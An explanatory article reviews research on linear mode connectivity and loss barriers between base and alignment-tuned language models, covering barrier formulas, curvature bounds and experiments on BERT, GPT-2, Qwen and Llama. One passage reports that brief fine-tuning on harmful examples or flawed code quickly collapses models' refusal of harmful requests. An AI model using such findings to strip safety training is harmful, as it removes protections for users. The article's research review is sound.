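# Linear mode connectivity and loss barriers between pretrained and alignment-tuned language models

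## What it means for two models to be linearly connected

Linear mode connectivity is a property of two neural networks with the same architecture. A "mode" is a trained solution with low loss. Each network is a long list of numbers, and every point on the straight line between the two lists is also a working network. The pair is linearly connected if the networks along the line perform about as well as the two at its ends. If performance collapses somewhere in between, a loss barrier separates them. Researchers first studied this property in image classifiers. They now also measure it in large language models, where the two ends may be a pretrained model and the assistant a developer made from it.

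### Weights, loss and the line

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it computes. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text of T tokens, this gives the loss per token:

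L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

θ stands for the weights, and the loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of this average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as one that chooses uniformly at random from ten tokens, so lower is better.

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower this loss on a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained as an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and further training moves the language model towards answers that score well. Either stage, or both in turn, produces a tuned model. The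 line between the base and tuned models exists because tuning normally changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement.

Subtracting the base weights from the tuned weights gives the weight difference Δ, also known as a task vector. The interpolated model at position λ has the weights

θ(λ) = θ_base + λΔ, with λ between 0 and 1.

The interpolated model is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. A weight that is 0.20 in the base model and 0.26 in the tuned model is 0.23 at the midpoint. Values of λ above 1 extrapolate past the tuned model along the same line.

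Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs, because a network multiplies weights from successive layers together. For example, suppose a network with a single hidden unit returns a·b·x for an input x, and the correct output is x. The network is then correct both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the network returns 0 for every input.

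### From curved paths to straight ones

Real networks behave much like the toy example when they start from different random weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers this way and measured the error along the straight line between their weights. For the network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error reached 90% at the centre of the line, the same as random guessing. They then looked for a path that avoided this rise, and the simplest they used had one bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and shifted the bend to lower it, until loss and error were nearly constant along the whole path.

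Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result independently. They placed intermediate networks along the straight line and moved each one toward lower loss, a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule. On the resulting paths between deep networks, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. They attributed this to spare capacity, because an extra neuron can replace another neuron's contribution while that neuron's role changes. Similarly, if the toy network has a second hidden unit, that unit can produce the output while the first unit's weights shrink to zero and return with both signs flipped. The total output stays at x throughout, although the straight line still passes through a network that returns 0.

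If almost any two trained networks have a low-loss curve between them, we learn little about a particular pair by finding one. A straight line is a stricter test because the endpoints fix it completely, leaving nothing to optimise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies and subtracted the mean error of the two ends from the highest error on the line. They counted the copies as connected if the difference was under 2%, a margin that allowed for noise.

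When the copies split at the very start of training, only those of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, ended up linearly connected. For every larger network, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of guessing, even though both copies had started from identical random weights. The larger networks' copies did end up linearly connected if they shared the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. (The last two networks were trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.) A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, and found the same barriers, so the result depended on the state the network had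 reached when the copies split.

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter found that small networks were linearly connected when they started from the same weights and learned separate portions of a digit dataset. This was the only earlier example of linear connection that Frankle and colleagues knew of.

### Two formulas for the barrier

The measure that Frankle and colleagues applied to classification error carries over directly to loss:

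mean form: max over λ of L(θ(λ)), minus ½[L(θ_base) + L(θ_tuned)]

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines it this way for any two networks, on the condition that the two endpoint losses are approximately equal. Recent definitions still include this condition, such as those in *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) and Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026).

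Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, proposed a different reference level. They draw a chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses, and ask how far the measured loss rises above it:

chord form: max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_base) + λL(θ_tuned)] }

The two forms agree when the endpoint losses are equal. When the losses differ, Entezari and colleagues prefer the chord, because it gives no barrier when the loss changes at a constant rate between the endpoints.

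A base model and its tuned version generally have different losses, since tuning optimizes for something other than predicting ordinary text. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) measured loss on Wikipedia text for four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. The base models' losses were 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. The following invented example uses a wider gap to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

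| Position on the line | Loss on web text | Perplexity | Chord | Loss minus chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (base model) | 2.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| λ = 1 (tuned model) | 2.6 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 0 |

The highest loss on this path is 2.6, at the tuned model, and the mean of the endpoints is 2.3. The mean form therefore gives a barrier of 0.3, even though the loss rises steadily along the path, so no interpolated model is worse than the tuned one. The chord form gives 0.1, the height of the loss curve above the chord at the midpoint. This corresponds to a perplexity about 10% above the chord's.

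When the loss rises or falls steadily along a path, its maximum is at an endpoint, so the mean form gives a barrier of half the gap between the endpoint losses even though the path has no hump. On Wang's four pairs, where the loss falls steadily from the tuned model to the base, that would be 0.02 to 0.045 nats. The two forms can differ by at most half the gap, so the choice hardly matters for a barrier of several nats but matters a great deal for one of a few hundredths of a nat. Below, "barrier" means the chord form unless stated otherwise.

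Measuring the barrier from the chord also has limits. As the example shows, a small positive barrier need not mean that any model on the line has broken down, and the barrier can be zero even when the tuned model predicts text very badly. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, guard against the second case by requiring comparable endpoint losses as well as a chord barrier near zero. A base and a tuned model with clearly different losses would fail that standard whatever the path between them. The looser usage, which depends only on the path, suits such pairs better.

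Theus and colleagues also define linear connectivity relative to a dataset, which matters more than usual when comparing base and tuned models. Instruction tuning lowers the loss on answers to requests, so along the line from the base model to the tuned one, the loss may rise on web text but fall on conversations. A barrier on one kind of text may not appear on the other.

How close to zero a barrier must be is a matter of convention. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the usual threshold as the expected random error in the loss estimate, which shrinks as the test text grows. The measured barrier also depends on how many points are tested along the line. Frankle and colleagues used 30, Kiss and colleagues 25 and Wang 11. A peak narrower than the spacing between points can be missed, so a measured barrier is a lower bound on the true one.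 Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint alone gave the barrier to within 0.0001 for their image classifiers, but their two networks were interchangeable products of the same training procedure. A base model and its tuned descendant are not interchangeable, so the barrier between them may not peak at the midpoint.

Papers that report these measurements often use the word "basin", some more carefully than others. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) strictly defines a basin as a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, has nearly constant loss, and is surrounded by higher loss. The definition requires straight lines because almost all low-loss solutions are connected if curves are allowed. Most papers use the word more loosely, for a connected region of weights where loss stays low or some score hardly changes.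 A flat line between two models is evidence that they share such a region, but it tests only one direction among billions.

### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Papers on linear connectivity draw their lines between quite different pairs of models, and results for one pair do not automatically hold for another.

Two models trained from different random starts are the hardest to connect. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing the output, so the same function can sit at many places in weight space, and nothing makes two separate runs settle on the same order. Theus and colleagues found low-loss lines between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, only after realigning their weights. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this approach to larger models. Tuning a base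 model creates no such mismatch unless it reorders the neurons.

Two models tuned from the same base are siblings, and they share all of their pretraining. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that siblings are considerably better connected than independently trained models. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barrier, in the mean form, between sibling language models tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank form. The barrier grew as the siblings trained for longer, but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between an "Instruct" model and a "Thinking" model, so its line also has no base model at either end.

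The experiment of Frankle and colleagues is about siblings as well. Their line joined the two finished copies. It did not run from the checkpoint where the copies parted to either of them, and that is the line that corresponds to a base model and its tuned version. The algebra shows how far apart the two questions are. If the siblings have weight differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the line between them consists of the models

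θ_base + (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂,

and it passes through the base model only if the two differences point in exactly opposite directions. Two siblings could thus lie in one flat region while a ridge separates both of them from their common ancestor.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured the straight-line distance in weight space between the two models in each pair, using image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on four other kinds of images. The figures are rounded.

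| Pictures used for tuning | Pretrained model and its tuned version | Two tuned from one pretrained model | Two trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |

On the first three datasets, two models trained from random weights ended up about four times as far apart as two tuned models. On the X-rays, all three distances were similar, but Neyshabur and colleagues still found a clear barrier between the models trained from random weights and none between those tuned from the same pretrained weights. The distance between two models is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the loss along the line between them.

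The remaining pair is the base model and the model tuned from it. This pair differs from siblings because one model is the other's starting point and the two have had different training objectives. People already average such pairs in practice. Crisostomi describes averaging a tuned model with its base to recover general skills that tuning had damaged, such as following instructions after heavy training on a narrow task. This can only help if the models between the two still work. One reason to expect they do is that tuning is short and gentle compared with pretraining and may never move the weights far from where they began.

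## The view that alignment tuning stays in the pretrained basin

On this view, alignment tuning moves a model a short way within a wide region of low loss that pretraining reached. The straight line between the base and tuned models then stays inside that region and crosses no loss barrier.

### Early evidence from image classifiers and GPT-2

The idea goes back to Neyshabur and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that a network trained from pretrained weights "stays in the same basin in the loss landscape". They found no barrier between two image classifiers tuned separately from the same pretrained weights, and the two also made similar mistakes and computed similar internal features. On chest X-rays, feature similarity in an early block of layers was 0.82 for such a pair, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.01 for two classifiers trained from random weights. Classifiers that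 started from identical random weights still had barriers between them, as Frankle and colleagues had also found for their larger networks, so the shared starting point had to be a pretrained one.

They interpolated only between tuned classifiers, so extending the result to the pretrained network requires a further inference. Their feature measurements suggest some caution about that inference. A tuned classifier resembled the pretrained network less than it resembled another classifier tuned from that network. The similarity index between a tuned classifier and the pretrained network was 0.46 in the same early block and only 0.05 in the last one.

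Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, applied the test to text. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then generated text with models whose weights lay on the line between the two copies. The text's perplexity, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, stayed level along the whole line, while its sentiment changed smoothly. After the prompt "The movie was", favourable words became steadily more likely towards the positive end and unfavourable words less likely.

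A text's perplexity under a second model measures its fluency, not the interpolated model's loss on held-out text. Rofin and colleagues also measured that loss, on about 400 models spread over the plane containing the pretrained model and both tuned copies. The plane includes the lines from the pretrained model to each copy, but the grid extended to four times each weight difference in both directions, so only about two of its steps fell between the pretrained model and either copy. That spacing is too coarse to rule out a narrow peak in the loss.

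They also took the pretrained weights and added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights. They compared this with running all three models separately and adding the same multiple of the difference between the copies' outputs to the pretrained model's output. The two methods gave nearly identical results for multiples between 0 and 1, although combining weights is not the same as combining outputs in general. They attributed the agreement to "lazy training", a regime in which the weights move so little that each output changes almost in proportion to the change in weights.

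### Why a short move should give a low barrier

If the outputs changed exactly in proportion, there could be no barrier at all. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The loss on a token is

log Σ exp(zⱼ) − z_correct

The loss is a convex function of the scores. If every score changes at a constant rate as λ goes from 0 to 1, the loss along the path is also convex, so it never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. A barrier can therefore come only from the nonlinear part of the network's response to its weights.

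We can bound the effect of that part with a little calculus. Let g(λ) be the loss at position λ on the line. Its second derivative is

g″(λ) = ‖Δ‖² c(λ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the weight difference and c(λ) is the curvature of the loss at that point in the direction of Δ, per squared unit of distance. Where c is negative, the loss curve bends downward, and only this kind of bending can lift it above the chord.

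Suppose that the curvature is never below −m anywhere on the line. Let h(λ) be the loss minus the chord, which is zero at both ends. The chord is straight, so h has the same second derivative as g, and this is at least −m‖Δ‖². Now compare h with the parabola

q(λ) = ½ m‖Δ‖² λ(1 − λ)

which is also zero at both ends and has a second derivative of exactly −m‖Δ‖². The difference h − q never bends downward and is zero at both ends, so it cannot be positive in between. Hence h is never above q. The parabola is highest at λ = ½, which gives

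loss barrier ≤ m‖Δ‖² / 8

The bound is proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance quarters the bound. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports measured distances between several versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B. The table combines these distances with a made-up value for m of 0.001 nats per squared unit of distance.

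| Move | Distance ‖Δ‖ | Bound on the barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Further tuning of the Instruct model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 3.14 | 0.0012 |
| Half the distance from the base to the Instruct model | 12.99 | 0.021 |
| Base model to Instruct model | 25.98 | 0.084 |
| Instruct model to its version for very long texts | 152.06 | 2.9 |

With this m, the barrier on the line from the base to the Instruct model could only be small, but the bound for the long-text version would allow a complete breakdown. The real m may be quite different, and the argument does not determine it. Measuring the curvature at the two finished models is not enough, because m must hold at every point on the line.

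The toy network from the previous section, which returns a·b·x, shows that curvature at the endpoints can fail to reveal a barrier between them. With the squared error at x = 1 as the loss, the straight path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 has a squared length of 8 and a lowest curvature of −2, so the bound is 2. The true barrier is 1. The loss curves upward at both ends and starts to bend downward only about a fifth of the way along. A short move from either end would therefore stay within the region where the loss curves upward, as this view of tuning supposes.

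Distance alone has no fixed meaning either. In the toy network, doubling a and halving b changes the distances between settings without changing any output. The relevant quantity is the product m‖Δ‖², so a long move through very flat terrain can have a lower barrier than a short move across a sharp ridge. Like the barrier, m depends on the text.

### Plateaus around tuned models

The strongest evidence that large language models sit in flat terrain comes from randomly perturbing their weights. Chen and colleagues moved each of three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size) step by step along a random direction in weight space. After each step, they tested the model on general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

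As the noise increased, scores hardly changed at first and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics and knowledge scores stayed at exactly 0.84 and 0.76 until the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.0015, and the refusal score stayed perfect up to 0.001. Coding was less robust, falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, 0.54 at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. The plateau for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral, so the robustness of safety training depends on the model.

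Larger models have wider plateaus. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had no recognisable plateau, and the 32-billion model's plateau was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Plateaus also widen during pretraining, although Chen and colleagues showed this only on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Both trends support the view that alignment tuning stays in the pretrained basin, since larger models with longer pretraining would have more room to be tuned without leaving it.

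An experiment on the same small model suggests that the flatness helps limit the rise in loss from tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained one copy normally and another with random noise added to its weights at each step, which forces training towards flatter regions. Before tuning, the loss on web text was 2.94 nats for the normal copy and 2.97 for the noisy one. After both were tuned on Alpaca, the losses were 3.49 and 3.37, a rise of 0.55 nats for the normal copy and 0.40 for the noisy one.

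A few random directions might not represent a space with seven billion dimensions, so they also ran a statistical test. They recorded whether the score stayed at its original level in each sampled direction, then used the number of successes to estimate a lower limit on the share of all random directions for which this holds. From 100,000 samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its full refusal score in more than 90% of directions at a noise level of 0.01, and in more than 65% at 0.02.

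The plateau's width is less well established than its shape, because these noise levels are hard to reconcile with the step-by-step results, where the refusal score was constant only up to 0.001 and coding had already fallen to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues also give the noise level in their theoretical example as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

Whether a plateau appears depends on the measure. The tests mark each generated answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. When Chen and colleagues instead used a benchmark based on the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to given text, the surface was smooth and had no flat floor. They use this to explain why they found a cliff where Peng and colleagues, who scored models by likelihood in 2024, found a gradual decline. The small GPT-2 model's loss on web text also rose gradually at first, from 3.05 nats without noise to 3.07, 3.13,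 3.29 and 3.68 as the noise increased in steps of 0.005, and then climbed steeply to 7.41 at 0.035.

One reason for the difference is that a pass/fail score does not react to small changes. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer until another token becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation. They asked nine perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, always taking the most probable token. All nine refused, so the model's behaviour was stable even though the wording varied. But a loss barrier is defined on the smooth likelihood surface, so we cannot infer from a plateau in scores whether the loss stays close to the chord.

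### The direction of tuning is not a random direction

Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, the weight change of a given length that does the most damage. All scores collapsed along this direction at the smallest distance they plotted. A model can therefore be almost perfectly robust to random weight changes and still fail after a small change in the worst direction.

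Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. From Qwen2.5-7B towards its official long-context version, the refusal score behaved much as it did along a random direction. The plateau was narrower along the direction of training on Alpaca. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful requests and compliant answers, refusals collapsed rapidly while knowledge, mathematics and coding remained intact. Two other directions came from programming examples, one set with hidden security flaws and one without. General knowledge was equally robust along both, but refusals broke down much sooner along the direction from the flawed code.

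Chen and colleagues' figures for the small GPT-2 model suggest that tuning harmed it far more than random noise of the same size would. They measured the loss on web text while tuning on mathematics moved the model a distance of 0.00005√d, where d is the number of weights. The loss rose from 3.05 to 3.39 nats. If the units are as they label them, random noise 300 times as long raised it only to 3.29. These results count against their assumption that ordinary tuning does less harm than noise of the same size, which is a natural one because tuning is meant to improve the model.

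Both results can be true because, in a space with seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one: the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00001. Sampling random directions, however many, therefore gives almost no information about the curvature along Δ. Chen and colleagues similarly explain why random noise misses the directions in which a language model's loss curves downward, which are the ones that matter for a barrier.

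The same problem affects the paper's comparison of distances. At a noise level of 0.003, a random disturbance of Qwen2.5-7B has a length of about 251, which the paper treats as the radius of the basin. The Instruct model lies only 25.98 from its base model, about a tenth of that radius. This is weaker support for the view than it appears, because the paper tested only chat models. It left out base models because these "are completely unable to engage in conversation" and cannot be scored. The base model therefore lies well inside the radius but lacks the scores that are supposed to be constant there, so the scores must change along Δ between the two models.

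This does not imply a barrier, because a score that falls at a steady rate from the tuned model to the base model never dips below the straight line between its endpoint values. But "the same basin" must allow some abilities to change. The view is still tenable if it means that the base and tuned models behave differently but performance does not break down anywhere on the line between their weights.

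The radius also doesn't predict where breakdowns occur. Training on harmful examples moved Qwen2.5-7B by just 0.071, although refusals soon collapse in the direction this kind of training takes. Conversely, Chen and colleagues report a distance of 359, beyond the radius, between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek derived from it. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* reports results for what appears to be the same pair, and average accuracy in mathematics improves along the line between them without collapsing.

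Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to the average score of a model under random noise with standard deviation σ. If tuning moves the weights by a distance D, this average can fall by at most

D / (√(2π) σ)

For σ = 0.003 and the distance of 25.98 between the base and Instruct models, the formula allows a score to fall by up to about 3,450, which is no constraint because a score can fall by at most 1. A stronger version of the theorem has a guarantee that only covers distances up to about 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the ordinary tuning runs they measured lie outside the guaranteed region.

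### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Experiments on reinforcement learning come closer to testing Δ itself. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same model with two methods. One, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The other, an evolution strategy, scores 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model and shifts the weights towards the perturbations that scored well, without using gradients.

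Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and, separately, with an evolution strategy on four tasks in turn: an arithmetic game, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension. The two methods reached broadly similar accuracy, but GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 after the first task and 1.84 after all four, while the evolution strategy moved them by 87.28 and 173.00. The two weight changes were almost perpendicular. The researchers then tested three evenly spaced points on the line between the two solutions. Accuracy changed smoothly and was often at least as high as at the ends, with no sign of a barrier after any of the four tasks.

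Their explanation is that most of the evolution strategy's movement is a random walk through directions that have no effect on the task. If α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of disturbed copies, a pure random walk has an expected squared length of

α²Td / N

With their settings and about four billion weights, this gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, almost exactly what they measured. A line that runs mostly along such flat directions can be long and still have a low barrier. In the bound above, ‖Δ‖ is then large but m is tiny.

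The landscape was not flat for every benchmark, though. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge outside the four tasks, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues also moved from the starting model towards each trained model, along the kind of line that joins a base model to its tuned version. Accuracy on the trained task rose quickly towards the GRPO solution and soon fell beyond it, while it rose more gradually towards the other solution. Continuing in the GRPO direction also harmed general abilities more than moving the same distance in a random direction. GRPO had thus found a narrow, steep direction, and its solution was connected to the starting model because GRPO stopped early.

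This evidence supports the view for reinforcement learning on specific tasks. But training started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. Hoy and colleagues also used accuracy to assess the line between the two solutions, and accuracy can stay level while the loss rises. They tested three interior points, which could miss a narrow peak in the loss.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how weights change during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer, determines whether a response earns a reward. They saved the model at intervals and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. The fit's R² is 1 if a weight changes at a perfectly constant rate. In a first run, R² was above 0.7 for more than 70% of the weights and typically near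 0.8. They found the same pattern in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights and several training algorithms. One of these runs started directly from a base model, Qwen3-8B.

The model's log-probabilities for individual tokens, measured on a fixed set of texts written by the starting model, also changed at a nearly constant rate. This is surprising in a network that multiplies weights from successive layers together. When a layer's weights and inputs both change steadily, their product contains a term that grows with the square of time. The same kind of term makes the toy network fail halfway between its two solutions. Wang and colleagues measured the squared term in a representative layer and found it negligible.

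If every weight changed at a constant rate, training would follow the straight line between the initial and final weights, and each interpolated model would be a stage that training had passed through. If the log-probabilities of a text also changed at a constant rate, the loss on that text would change linearly between its initial and final values. The measurements are close enough to this ideal to make a large barrier unlikely on such texts. But they are not a barrier test, because an R² of 0.8 leaves room for curvature and nobody evaluated the interpolated models.

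A straight path through weight space can also lead to a worse model. When Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, accuracy on a mathematics competition dropped by roughly 30%, but the weights moved just as steadily. When they extrapolated from the first 300 steps of a normal run, accuracy improved up to a point corresponding to about step 900 and then declined.

The most important limit for alignment tuning is that R² was typically only about 0.4 in supervised training, where the model imitates given answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the steadiness of RLVR to its noisy reward, which makes the details of individual examples cancel out and leaves a common drift. Consistent with this, adding artificial noise to supervised training raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58. But instruction tuning is supervised and is usually the first stage after pretraining,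 so the argument applies least to the stretch of training that leaves the base model. A curved path doesn't necessarily mean there is a barrier on the straight line between the models, but a straight path would have been one reason to expect no barrier.

### A shared basin need not be convex

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* presents the strongest form of the view, as a theorem that any two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are linearly connected. The proof starts from a "same-basin" theorem, credited to Neyshabur and colleagues, which states that fine-tuned models remain in the basin of the model they came from. It then describes a basin as a connected region of low loss and concludes that the straight line between two models in the same basin cannot leave it. If the proof worked, it would also cover the line from the base model to the tuned one.

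The proof starts from an observation by Neyshabur and colleagues, who found no barriers in particular image classifiers but did not prove that fine-tuning must always behave this way. The last step is a more serious problem, because a connected region can be curved. In a horseshoe-shaped region, one can walk from one tip to the other without leaving it, but the straight line between the tips runs outside. The conclusion follows only if the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof assumes in brackets that the basin is "approximately convex in the local neighborhood", which, for the models in question, is nearly the same as assuming the result.

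The toy network's output is correct whenever a·b = 1, and the positive settings that satisfy this form one unbroken curve of zero loss. Suppose two tuned versions start at a = b = 1 and move along the curve in opposite directions, to (2, ½) and (½, 2). The curve still connects them to each other and to the starting point at zero loss, but halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 1.25 and the output is about 1.56 times the correct answer. At the midpoint between the starting point and the first tuned version, (1.5, 0.75), the output is 12.5% too high. If the two versions had moved only to (1.1, 0.91) and (0.91, 1.1), the error at their midpoint would be about 1%, because a short enough piece of the curve is almost straight.

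*System 1&2 Synergy* also reports that the Instruct and Thinking models it interpolates have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, and takes this to show that they are linearly connected. Two sets of weights of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14% of that length. As with the bound, we cannot tell whether this distance is short enough for linear connectivity without knowing the curvature between the models.

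Neyshabur and colleagues' formal definition requires a basin to be convex, so the straight line between any two models in it stays inside the basin. But the definition requires the loss to be close to its mean only on average over the whole region. A line has no volume in a region with billions of dimensions, so the loss along it could be high without affecting that average. Confirming that two models in such a basin are linearly connected therefore still requires checking the loss along the line between them.

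The proof requires a limit, m in the bound, on how sharply the loss bends downward along this line. The limit can be looser when the move is shorter, and longer training generally makes the move longer.

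## The view that the connection is conditional and can break

On this view, two models can share a pretrained starting point and still have a loss barrier between them. Whether the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights depends on how much pretraining came first, how long and how fast tuning moved the weights, and whether tuning refined the model's way of doing a task or replaced it.

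### Tuned copies that learned different rules

The best-known counterexample comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers mostly adapted to classify texts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 copies of BERT tuned on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random initial weights of the classification head, a small final layer added for tuning that turns BERT's output into a label.

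All the copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI questions, but they differed on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap as a shortcut. Such a model will conclude that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words.

Juneja and colleagues measured the MNLI loss along the line between each pair of copies. Copies that did well on HANS were linearly connected to each other, as were copies that did badly, but the loss rose between a good copy and a bad one. Clustering the copies using only these losses separated 12 from the other 88. The small group averaged 83.9% on MNLI and the large group 84.4%. On the HANS questions where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the small group averaged 9.6% and the large group 30.1%.

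They measured the separation with the convexity gap, the highest chord barrier on any stretch of the line. The ordinary barrier uses only the chord between the line's two ends, so it can miss a hump when the loss first dips below its endpoint values. They also searched for a reordering of neurons that would bring the copies closer together and found none, so mismatched neurons probably did not cause the barriers.

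More training did not generally remove the split. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 copies during tuning on QQP, a dataset in which a model must judge whether two questions are duplicates. Copies near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one, but those at its centre became more firmly separated. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one copy in 48 was disconnected from the rest.

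The randomly initialized classification head seems to have contributed to the divergence between models. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Tuning a base model into an assistant normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so it lacks this source of divergence.

A common reply is that BERT had too little pretraining. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, so longer pretraining may be why the barriers no longer separated copies by strategy. However, the barriers between individual copies were still about as high as those between BERT copies.

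Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and saved it at intervals. From each saved checkpoint, they tuned two copies on MNLI with different random initial weights and measured accuracy along the line between them. The drop in accuracy in the middle of the line shrank as pretraining went on. When tuning changed all the weights, the drop disappeared for checkpoints with more than 6,250 steps of pretraining, about 5% of the computation used to train BERT.

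This is hard to reconcile with the BERT result, because a model with twenty times as much pretraining should then have produced connected copies too. The small sample may be part of the explanation, since Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times. If 12% of copies fall into a second cluster, about 21% of random pairs have one copy in each cluster, and a sample of three pairs would contain no such pair about half the time. More pretraining probably improves connectivity, but neither experiment establishes an amount that guarantees it.

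### When tuning replaces what pretraining taught

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, compared pretrained networks with their tuned versions, though only in image classifiers. They added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 photographs, a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position revealed the correct class. They trained networks on data containing these boxes, tuned them on photographs without boxes, and measured accuracy along the line between each network's weights before and after tuning.

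At small and medium learning rates, the two networks stayed linearly connected on images with boxes, and the tuned network still relied on the box. In a related experiment, 60% of the pretraining images had boxes, and tuning used a small learning rate and 2,500 images without boxes. The tuned network correctly classified 75.8% of photographs without a box, but only 17.5% of those with a box in a random position. When the researchers replaced the photograph and kept the box, 90.1% of the network's answers matched the box's class.

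At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the tuned network ignored the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if every pretraining image had contained a box that gave the right answer. Such a network had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so it had to learn a new way to classify them during tuning.

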